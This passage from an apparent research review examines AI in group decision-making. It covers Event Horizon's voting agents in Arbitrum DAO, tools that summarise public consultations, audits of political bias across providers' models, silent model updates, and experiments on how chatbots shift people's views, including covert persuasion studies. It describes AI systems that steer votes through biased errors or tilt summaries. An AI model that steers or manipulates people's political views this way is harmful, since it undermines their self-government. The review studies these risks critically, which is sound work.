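Event Horizon defended the agents by arguing that a thousand agents representing a thousand users with 95 percent accuracy are clearly better than ten people representing themselves perfectly. In its view, it doesn't matter who casts a vote as long as it reflects the user's wishes.

This argument is reasonable if the errors fall evenly on both sides. Suppose 480 of the thousand users favor a proposal and 520 oppose it. If 5 percent of the agents on each side vote the wrong way, the proposal still fails, 482 to 518. But if the model is biased toward approval and all 50 errors turn no votes into yes votes, the proposal passes, 530 to 470. The accuracy is 95 percent in both cases. Under the pool's rules, the second result would have moved all 7 million ARB to the other side.

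The agents may have shared errors, because they were not very different from one another. The revised version of Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* calls this lack of differentiation one of the greatest limitations of AI voting. It explains that instructions alone make only subtle differences to how agents reason, and that stronger differences require further training. A group of 150 agents that reason similarly provides fewer than 150 independent judgments.

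The agents did not always agree, though. In December 2025, the pool split 187 to 173 against a plan to pay active delegates, with 11 abstentions, as Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* shows. Only delegates with at least 200,000 ARB could qualify, so small holders had reason to be divided. Eight agents voting the other way would have reversed the pool's position, and on a question this close, even a slight bias in the model could matter more than anything a user wrote.

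The company intended to check the agents' accuracy by following up with users after votes and seeing whether they kept using the service. Continued use is a poor measure because it doesn't distinguish satisfied users from those who set up an agent in two minutes and forgot about it. The company could have used the chat logs for a better test, by asking a random sample of users how they would vote before their agents did and then checking whether the mismatches favored one side. Its updates include turnout, new features and anecdotes, but no such comparison.

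A founder of x23.ai, a rival service, worried that lending so much voting power to one company would crowd out other experiments. Another delegate suggested giving several AI agents small amounts of voting power and observing where they agreed and disagreed. If the agents had received the same proposals and the same users' preferences, delegates could have learned much about the models from differences in their votes. Event Horizon replied that it wanted to build its own product and that others were free to run a broader program.

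### The cut, and the silence afterward

In May 2025, L2BEAT proposed that the DAO decide whether it still wanted this arrangement. The DAO had agreed to lend votes to people, and nobody had asked it about AI agents. Members could leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000, or take it all back. A later post in L2BEAT's thread reports that they chose the cut and that the other 6.9 million ARB went back toward the treasury.

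Some delegates disliked AI voting on principle. Many more wrote that they wanted the experiment to continue, but at a size too small to change the outcome of a vote. The most prominent objection to cutting the pool was practical. The DAO was struggling to reach its quorum, and the pool always voted.

Event Horizon supported the proposal, and so did its pool, by 189 votes to 25, with 3 for taking everything back and 1 abstention. The agents read the forum, where the company had already endorsed the change, so we can't conclude much about their independence from their apparent willingness to vote away nearly all of their own power.

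The company had earlier offered to abstain from contentious votes that its pool was likely to decide. Abstaining would have prevented the most obvious kind of steering, in which the pool's votes tip the result, but it would not have limited the influence of the summaries and opinion counts, which are free to post and require no tokens.

Shreves writes that the remaining loan expired around September 2025 and that the DAO did not renew it. The pool still recorded 371 votes in December on the plan to pay delegates, and these went narrowly against it. The DAO adopted the plan anyway, and L2BEAT's *governance review 84* (2026) reports that the program began on January 1. Goverland's pages for *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, *Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds* and *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins* show only one vote from the pool in February 2026, two in March, and none in April and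 May. Several hundred people rarely lose interest within the same two months, so the agents had most likely stopped running.

Other services closed around the same time. According to Shreves, x23.ai, which summarized proposals for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025. The voting platform Tally, which served Arbitrum and more than 500 other organizations, closed in March 2026. Shreves mainly blames a lack of funding, since everyone benefits from good summaries but hardly anyone pays for them. In Event Horizon's case, he also blames the switch to agents without permission. None closed because somebody had caught it steering members, but none had been tested well enough to rule out steering.

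### An agent that agrees with past votes

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested AI voting on more than 3,300 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Uniswap and Aave. For each proposal, an agent based on GPT-4o mini gathered the text, forum comments, similar earlier proposals, the progress of the vote and market data, then picked the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth. Its choice matched the actual outcome in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter.

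A high match is easy to achieve if nearly every proposal passes. The study's breakdown by proposal type helps show how much of the result a high pass rate could explain.

| Type of proposal | Number | People's agreement with the outcome | Agent's agreement with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no vote, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes/no vote, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
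| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

About 81 percent of the agent's matches come from the proposals in the first row. Capponi and colleagues don't report how many of those proposals passed, but they do report that the winning option typically had 99 percent of the voting power, so most of these votes were barely contested. If 99 percent of the first-row proposals passed, an agent that approved all of them without reading them and got half of the other proposals right would match 87 percent of all outcomes. The actual agent's reading and reasoning would then have added between five and six percentage points to its match rate.

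The agent's lead over people is also smaller than it looks. People's 76.6 percent agreement rate is an average over individual voters, who took part in different sets of proposals. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of proposals raises it to about 88 percent and cuts the agent's lead from 16 points to between 4 and 5.

Close votes are a better test. In the 156 cases where the winning option had 60 percent of the voting power or less, the agent matched the result 54.2 percent of the time. On the 118 yes/no votes in this group, it matched 58.1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. A version that decided at the start, without the running tally or the debate, still matched 91.7 percent overall, so seeing the votes come in does not explain the agent's high overall match rate.

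Capponi and colleagues see the strong match as support for using the agent as a substitute for an average voter. But people who are represented well don't always agree with the majority. If a quarter of the members oppose each winning option, agents that represent every member perfectly will match the outcome 75 percent of the time. Giving everyone an agent that matches it 92.5 percent of the time would remove most of the opposing votes. In the housing cooperative, members who want to keep the floor-area rule would find their own agents voting for income-based rent because most similar cooperatives had chosen it.

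None of this measures influence, because the votes were over before the agent read the proposals and no member saw its recommendations. An agent could match every past outcome by predicting well and have no effect, or match only half of the close votes and still decide several of them if it controlled enough tokens. Once an agent casts real votes, its match rate is also misleading because those votes help produce the outcomes it is compared with. Measuring influence would require putting similar proposals to a vote with and without the agent, ideally chosen at random.

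### Governments that sort what the public writes

Governments mostly use AI to organize written responses from the public before officials make a decision. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult for this purpose. Its first live use, which the government announced in May 2025, was on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation drew more than 2,000 responses. Consult proposed a list of themes for each open question, Scottish officials checked and refined the list, and the tool then assigned each response to themes.

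Officials also reviewed every response themselves. The government reported that the officials and the tool agreed most of the time, and that their disagreements barely changed the ranking of the themes. This check was more demanding than most of the audits described earlier, because the officials knew the subject and were working on a real decision.

However, a stable ranking is mainly evidence about the common themes. The tool could miss a suggestion that three people in a hundred might make, such as the hardship fund, without changing the order of the themes above it. And since the tool drafted the list, officials may have found it easier to correct the themes on it than to notice missing ones. In a stricter test, one team would draw up themes before seeing the tool's list. Agreement about themes doesn't show whether officials would have decided differently without the tool, so to detect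 steering, two teams would have to write policy recommendations from the same responses, one with Consult and one without.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI but left more of the work to residents. In early 2025, local leaders asked how the area should develop over the next 25 years. Around 8,000 people used Pol.is to submit about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on Gemini models, grouped the ideas by topic and summarized the results. More than half of the ideas were supported by at least 80 percent of those who voted on them.

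That level of agreement came from residents' votes, which a computer can add up without a language model, so a bias in Gemini could not have created it. The model could still have affected which ideas got attention, through the topics it chose and the wording of its summaries. Anyone with the voting data could check this by listing the most popular ideas and seeing which of them the summaries left out. The agreement was probably due in part to the task, since participants could support both a new park and better roads without saying which should wait. They also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of the city.

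### What it would take to see values change

Event Horizon, Consult and Bowling Green measured turnout, agreement with officials and support for ideas, but none of them repeatedly asked the same people what they favored, starting before the AI arrived. No published study appears to have done this in any community that uses AI for its decisions. The Weibo study in the discussion of opinion counts compared sentiment before and after, but only over days and among whoever happened to post. The evidence from real use so far can't confirm or rule out value drift.

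DAOs seem a good place to look for value drift because their voting records go back years and show each account's history. Event Horizon's pool is especially useful because its members voted first without agents and then with them, before the pool ended abruptly. A researcher could look up how members voted with their own tokens in each of the three periods. But only about 18 people a month voted in the pool before the agents came, so there are few histories to compare. If the later members voted differently, that may only mean that different people had joined. One person can also hold several accounts.

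A study designed for the purpose would follow similar communities with and without the AI, then switch the AI off to see whether any change lasts. It would also need two kinds of data that voting records don't contain:

- private surveys of the same members every few months, beginning before the AI's introduction, with questions about principles as well as current proposals;
- a record of the comments the AI received, what it wrote, who saw it, and which model and instructions produced it.

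Finding enough comparison communities is the hardest part, because each community counts as roughly one observation, however many members it has. By the same rule of thumb as for individuals, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between communities takes about 64 with the AI and 64 without. A service the size of x23.ai, with 29 DAOs, would have been too small. Tally, with more than 500, could have run such a comparison by introducing summaries in a randomly chosen half first and surveying everyone along the way. It could also have split the half with summaries between two providers' models.

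House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* offers a smaller opportunity for study. House of Stake, which governs the NEAR blockchain network, is developing AI delegates and presents itself as a live site for research. It could randomly choose which members get a delegate first and compare them with the other members over a year or two. This would test whether having a delegate changes what a person favors. But members with and without delegates would still argue in the same forum, so if the effect spread between them, the comparison would understate it.

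## How the values of models differ between providers

Splitting a community between two companies' models, as Tally could have done, is worth the expense only if the models differ. Providers have published much about the values they want their models to have. Researchers have separately measured what the models write about politicians and policies, but their results depend heavily on the test they used.

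### What providers say they want

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, and released a new version in January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that people across the political spectrum should by default be able to see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally not volunteer political opinions. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits. Askell and Carlsmith also admit that the ethics they describe are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions."

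Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to produce training data and rank possible answers, so it affects the model before any customer writes an instruction. Anthropic has also experimented with training Claude on short descriptions of its character. In one of them, Claude's role is to inform people, not to push them to challenge their perspectives, which is also a choice between values. The chatbot that improved group discussions in the self-reflection experiment comes close to doing what this description discourages, because it asked people what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

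OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, says that models should default to objectivity and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, users can change the rule "Assume an objective point of view" but not the ban on helping with targeted political manipulation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Both the pledge and the phrase about an agenda concern intentions, so ChatGPT could tilt the cooperative's summary because of its training data without anyone breaking either.

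xAI, which makes Grok, publishes some of the prompts it uses. These are working instructions for particular products, and they say less about the company's values. Tsirtsis and colleagues reprint the one behind the "Explain this post" button on X, which contains four guidelines:

- include only context that is directly relevant and surprising, informative, educational or entertaining;
- avoid stating the obvious;
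- provide "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective;
- use scientific studies or data, prefer peer-reviewed research, and be critical of sources.

"Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring whether it offends anyone. xAI therefore asks for objectivity, as OpenAI does, but also asks for suspicion of the mainstream.

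Providers in China must also follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. These rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, and call for steps against discrimination. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't directly govern a foreign committee that downloads a Chinese model. But if a company trained the model to comply with the rules, the downloaded model still reflects that training.

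Anthropic and OpenAI both describe balance as a default that customers can change. The Chinese rules require providers to uphold specific political values, and customers can't waive this requirement. xAI's guideline is harder to classify, because its effect depends on which narratives Grok treats as mainstream.

### Describing 3,991 political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, measured models' leanings without asking for their opinions. The paper later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They selected 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history and tested 19 models in up to six languages, with two requests per person:

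1. The model receives a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," and writes a description.
2. In a new conversation, the same model reads the description and judges what its writer probably thinks of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

The researchers also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags to create a profile for every combination of model and language. One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55 percent of the variation among these profiles.

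The models' values depended heavily on the language of the request. They tended toward the progressive end in English, French and Spanish, and toward the opposite end in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. In a housing cooperative whose members speak different languages, the same model could therefore describe a politician more or less favorably depending on the language a member used.

Ratings also varied by region. The two models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and gave lower ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, whom Western models rated comparatively highly. The table shows three narrower comparisons, in which each model answered in the main language of its home country.

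| Comparison | The first rated these people higher | The second rated these people higher |
|---|---|---|
| US models and Chinese models | Hong Kong opposition politicians, Chinese human rights activists | Mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders |
| Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok | People associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability | People associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance |
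| Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan | People associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups | People associated with economic strategy and central planning |

Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well internationally. If so, a company's customers may influence its model's values as much as its home country does. Of the other American models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini.

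Each model rated its own descriptions, so the ratings reflect both how it writes and how it reads. Two models could write equally warm descriptions and still get different scores if one detected warmth more readily. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often misjudged the stance of arguments it had written. For the comparisons by language and region, Buyl and colleagues subtracted each group's average, which removes a general tendency to read texts as positive but not a tendency to do so only for certain kinds of politicians. Having every model rate every other model's descriptions would separate writing from reading.

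The title also overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues infer that companies' design choices matter, because models differ by region as well as by language, but they lacked the information to identify causes. The two models from Arab countries were among the smaller ones in the study, so size may explain part of their distance from the others. Newer versions have since replaced Grok 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the American models in the study.

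### Writing about Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) audited six newer models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 13, 2026. The audit combined 77 writing tasks in Swedish, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, with 107 policy propositions, most of them from online quizzes that match voters with parties. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 prompts per model.

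Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into six categories: only in favor, mostly in favor, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers converted the first five into scores from +2 to −2. The table shows the results for neutral prompts. The first column of numbers counts the propositions on which at least half of a model's answers were neutral, and the second counts those on which at least half argued only in favor. The correlation shows how similarly two models ranked the propositions, and the distance shows how far apart their scores were. Both are averages over a model's comparisons with the other five.

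| Model | Mostly neutral | Mostly one-sided support | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, although they come from the United States, China and France. GPT ranked the propositions much as they did but gave far more neutral answers, which explains its large distance from them. Grok ranked the propositions differently, especially on migration, crime and gender.

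| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Sweden should repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The last two propositions point in opposite political directions, yet the other five models supported both on average. No model argued mostly against any of the 107 propositions, probably because of how the requests were worded. In the paper's example, the "neutral" version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that follows this instruction will write in favor. Grok gave one-sided support to 50 propositions and GPT to 2, but this difference may mainly show how literally each model follows requests. Following requests literally can't explain why Grok supported a third legal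 gender less than the other models did and repealing the existing law more, so its ranking of the propositions is better evidence of a political lean than the number it supported.

Some of the one-sidedness may also come from the limit on answer length. The researchers capped each answer at about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, and kept answers that the cap had cut off, so an essay cut off before it reached its objections would count as entirely in favor. Human coders had not finished checking the classifications when the paper came out.

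Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure is a poor guide to party sympathy. A model that answered every prompt neutrally would be one point from a mild party position and two points from a strong one, so it would appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever they were.

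### How a deployer can outweigh a provider

With the Swedish prompts, instructions easily overrode the models' defaults and made more difference than which company had trained the model. The models wrote that a proposition was a good idea in 83 to 93 percent of cases when asked to, and that it was a bad idea in 97 to 99 percent. Switching between the positive and negative prompts would therefore have moved each model's average score by at least 1.4 points, even if all the remaining answers had taken the opposite side as strongly as possible. With neutral prompts, the two most different models, GPT and Grok, were 0.57 points apart on average.

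Bias that appears without being requested is more worrying than bias that follows from instructions, because few committees would openly ask for a one-sided summary. The instructions for the "Explain this post" button on X don't mention abortion, but in the audit described earlier, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than posts supporting abortion rights, with a plausible range from 9 to 38. Grok also contradicted posts supporting abortion rights 4 points more often than pro-life posts.

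In tests that removed the four guidelines one at a time, the one about "based insights" and mainstream narratives accounted for 20 of the 24 points and all of the smaller gap. The guideline about relevant context led to more neutral claims, and the one about scientific evidence led to more claims that took a side, but neither significantly increased both biases.

The sentence takes no position on abortion, so the pro-life tilt must come from what Grok had already learned to associate with "based" and "mainstream narratives". Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the instructions only to Grok. The same sentence might have a weaker or even opposite effect on Claude or GPT, so the experiment can't fully separate the deployer's influence from the provider's.

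X and xAI also belong to the same group of companies, which makes this an unusual case of a deployer outweighing a provider, but the mechanism doesn't depend on common ownership. A software firm that sold the cooperative a summarizing tool could unintentionally bias every summary by adding a sentence about "fresh thinking" or "hard truths" to the tool's prompt. This bias would be easier to remove than one acquired in training, since the firm would only have to delete the sentence.

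Deployers can also lose a provider's safeguards without noticing. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic added rules about neutral terminology and unsolicited opinions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic's system prompts apply only in its own apps, so a committee using software that another company built directly on the model would get the leanings from Claude's training without these instructions.

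### Why tests disagree about the same model

Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness by giving them pairs of requests from opposing sides and grading whether the two answers are equally good. According to Fortune, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Grok and Gemini are almost tied on this test, although their predecessors were at opposite ends of the American models in the study by Buyl and colleagues, and Grok stood apart from the other models in Sweden.

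These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. The Swedish audit also found that Grok argued for or against a proposition on request nearly every time, which is roughly the behavior that Anthropic's test scores highly. A model can help both sides equally well and still lean toward one when nobody names a side, as when a committee just asks for "a summary".

Even-handedness scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and a GPT model as graders. Claude appears to have put more weight on whether both answers had similar depth, evidence and structure. It marked some pairs down because the answer for one side was more persuasive, even though both were helpful.

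*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found a much larger disagreement between graders. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI generates entirely with Grok. Four models judged whether the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 members of government were neutral. DeepSeek called 86.9 percent of all the articles neutral, while Claude called only 25 percent neutral. Whether an audit found the articles mostly neutral or widely biased would therefore depend on which of these models it used.

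All four judges nevertheless rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Claude found the largest difference, and Grok, which is made by the same company as Grokipedia, found the smallest. The judges considered 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles biased, compared with 30 percent for Wikipedia. They found that Grokipedia particularly favored politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favored social liberals. Length may account for part of the gap. Earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer, and a longer article gives a judge more sentences to object to.

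The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which could have favored Wikipedia. When they rated a sample again without the definition, 86 percent of the labels stayed the same. This makes the comparison between the two encyclopedias more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

Evaluations disagree about Grok's political leaning. Vlahos and colleagues cite one that places Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model among eight. The two evaluations tested different versions with different questions, so both could be right.

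*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reviews further weaknesses of questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models' positions on forced-choice questions change when the models can answer freely. Barmettler (2026) found that models' positions on abstract principles don't predict how they vote on concrete referendums. Similarly, a cooperative that chose a model by its score on a political quiz couldn't rely on that score to predict how the model would summarize comments about rent. In the editing audit described earlier, models from different families mostly pushed posts in similar directions, which is another reason for caution.

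Some critics reject the idea of a neutral model. Buyl and colleagues cite philosophers, including Foucault and Gramsci, who argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology. They therefore map how models differ from each other and decline to say which are biased. This argument is a serious problem for any claim that a model is "left-wing" in an absolute sense, but much less of a problem for claims of directional bias, which are judged against the text the model was given. For example, a reader can compare a summary with the original and see that it turned a member's condition into a request, without needing a theory of political neutrality.

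### New versions under old names

A provider's model can also change from one week to the next. Vasilyev tested this from September 13 to October 12, 2026, using five chatbot configurations (one from Mistral, one from Google and three from Anthropic) as an ordinary customer would. Twice a day, each configuration rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, and also judged the long-term effects of 15 hypothetical reforms.

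All five chatbots gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones, and all ranked the four in the same order. When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, one score was positive and the other negative in only about 4 percent of cases. The study can't show whether this agreement reflects shared evidence or a shared lean. The study also included neither Grok nor GPT, the two models that stood out in Sweden.

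Three times during the month, the judgments changed without any announcement that told users to expect it.

| Service | When | What changed | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Reforms rated as less effective and less contested | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between September 15 and 21 | Scores closer to zero, more words of doubt | Nothing |
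| Mistral | From September 27 onward | Milder scores, lower confidence | A renamed option and, a day later, a missing one |

Vasilyev identified the five unusual days for Opus 5 by looking at the data, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. Comparing all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it still showed a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures. The cause is unknown. For Sonnet 5, the different knowledge cutoff suggests that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name on those days.

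Gradual change over 25 days was usually smaller than the differences between providers. The Claude and Gemini configurations differed from their own earlier scores by about 0.5 to 0.6 points on average, and from other providers' models on the same day by about 0.7 to 0.9.

Vasilyev cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the right, often when a new version came out, and more hedging over time. If shifts like this continue, two studies of one provider could get different results because they took place a year apart. Testing whether such differences also change the views of people who read the output requires experiments with them.

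The Mistral change shows how much a comparison between providers can depend on its date. Mistral's scores for presidential actions were 0.85 points away from the average of the other four configurations before the switch and 0.51 points away afterward. A researcher using the same questions would have found a gap two-thirds larger in mid-September than in October.

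## Experiments that compare providers' effects on people's views

Two models can write differently about a policy and still have the same effect on people's opinions of it. To learn whether the provider matters, researchers have to randomly assign people to different companies' models and measure how much their views change. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this with six models in *DeliberationBench*. DeliberationBank, which tested summaries, is a separate project.

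### Deliberative polls as a standard

An AI that changes someone's mind about a tax may have explained how the tax works or presented only one side. People who disagree about the tax will also disagree about whether the change is an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compare the AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a process many people consider fair.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s, and organizers have since held more than 150. Randomly chosen citizens take a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and then take a second survey. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes an online version in which 5 to 12 people usually share a room and an automated moderator limits each turn to 45 seconds.

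In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue that an AI should influence people much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. Suppose the housing cooperative held such a poll and support for income-based rent rose from 50 to 55 percent. It would be reassuring if an AI also raised support, but a drop to 45 percent would need explaining. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which rent rule is better.

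The argument assumes that people in these polls change their minds mainly because of information, reflection and discussion, and that another random sample would have changed its views in a similar way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefings, and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. An AI might even do better than a poll. Somebody who talks to a 2025 model about solar power may learn facts that weren't available during the 2021 climate poll, and a larger change of view caused by those facts would not be a flaw in the model. The researchers therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and they don't want companies to train models to match the polls.

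### Similar directions, but no narrowing of differences

The 4,088 participants, all from the United States, each received one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They rated the topic's proposals from 0 to 10, talked with the model, and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The conversations on the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average.

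The 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting, but more than half concern how chatbots should behave. The chatbot proposals are useful for checking for self-serving influence because providers have a stake in them.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. However, the control group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier, which weakens this evidence. The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the association, but they don't establish that the AI conversations closely reproduced the polls.

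About 44 percent of people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Part of this movement occurs because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the political polls but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations, at 0.03 points wider. People's ratings became more spread out after talking to an AI, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

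Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more than a human opponent would. If a model encourages both supporters and opponents, both groups become more certain and the average view stays the same. A simpler explanation is that nobody in these conversations had to face a person who disagreed.

Deliberative polls don't always reduce disagreement. Goyal and colleagues analyzed two large international polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2022 poll, disagreement increased on 28 of 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, the source of DeliberationBench's chatbot proposals, it decreased on 40 of 44. But it also decreased on nearly all of them among people who took the survey twice without deliberating, so some of the decrease seen in polls may come from repeating the survey.

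### How large a difference could have gone unnoticed

Hewitt and colleagues tested, separately for each topic, whether the six models had changed people's views differently. The difference was significant only for emissions targets (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. With 12 topics, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the differences between models were fairly small and call this encouraging.

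The experiment was large, but it divided people among 12 topics and six models, so only about 43 people discussed a given topic with a given model. As a rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups requires 16/d² people in each, so groups of 43 can reveal only differences of about 0.6 or more. Measuring people's views beforehand would lower that threshold to about 0.37 if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. These figures only approximate the sensitivity of the researchers' test, which considers all six models and several proposals together.

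A difference of 0.37 standard deviations is about as large as the entire effect of an AI that openly tries to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured that effect at 0.36 in one conversation about universal basic income. DeliberationBench might therefore have missed a case where one company's model substantially changed people's views on a single topic and another's didn't change them.

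Combining the topics gives about 511 people per model, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations under the same assumption. The combined comparison is better evidence that no model was much more influential overall. But a model that moved people left on taxes and right on voting could have the same overall influence as one that did the opposite.

DeliberationBench's 12 topics also do not include migration, crime or gender, the issues on which Grok differed most from the other models in the Swedish audit. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the issues on which the choice of provider seems most likely to matter.

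### Discussing is a different task from summarizing

Participants could send an opening message that asked the model to help them explore their own views. The model's only hidden instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. This is close to how someone might use a chatbot alone, but not to how the cooperative uses one. A member in a conversation can ask for the other side's best argument, but she can't ask about the hardship fund if the summary left it out and she doesn't know that anyone proposed it.

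Everyone also receives the same summary, so one odd sentence in it can affect all 100 members of the cooperative. When 43 people talk to one model separately, an odd remark in one conversation affects only one person. Comparing providers' summaries would require several from each model, because a quirk of a single text could be mistaken for a property of the company. None of the experiments in this section compared providers' summaries or drafts.

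DeliberationBench also did not follow participants after the conversation. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of what might happen over a longer period. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The users' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single openly persuasive conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

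The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up, and 40 percent of these users never encountered it. Ten-minute experiments on an assigned topic may therefore exaggerate a chatbot's everyday influence. The cooperative is different because its committee sends everybody a text about rent just before they vote on it.

### When models have instructions to persuade

Differences between providers do appear when researchers use larger groups and tell the models which side to take. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments with 19,145 people. The table shows by how many percentage points each company's model increased agreement with the side it argued for, compared with people who had no political conversation. In August, every model argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants or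 against a higher minimum wage. In November, the models argued against the participant's view on these two issues.

| Company | Immigration, August 2025 | Minimum wage, August 2025 | Both issues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Google | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |

Claude models were the most persuasive in all three columns, and Grok was usually the least. The gap between the highest and lowest figures was about 4 points in August and 7 in November. By the same rule of thumb, reliably detecting a 6-point gap between two models would take up to 1,100 people per model, or somewhat fewer with good measurements of their earlier views. An experiment with groups of 43 would easily miss a gap of this size.

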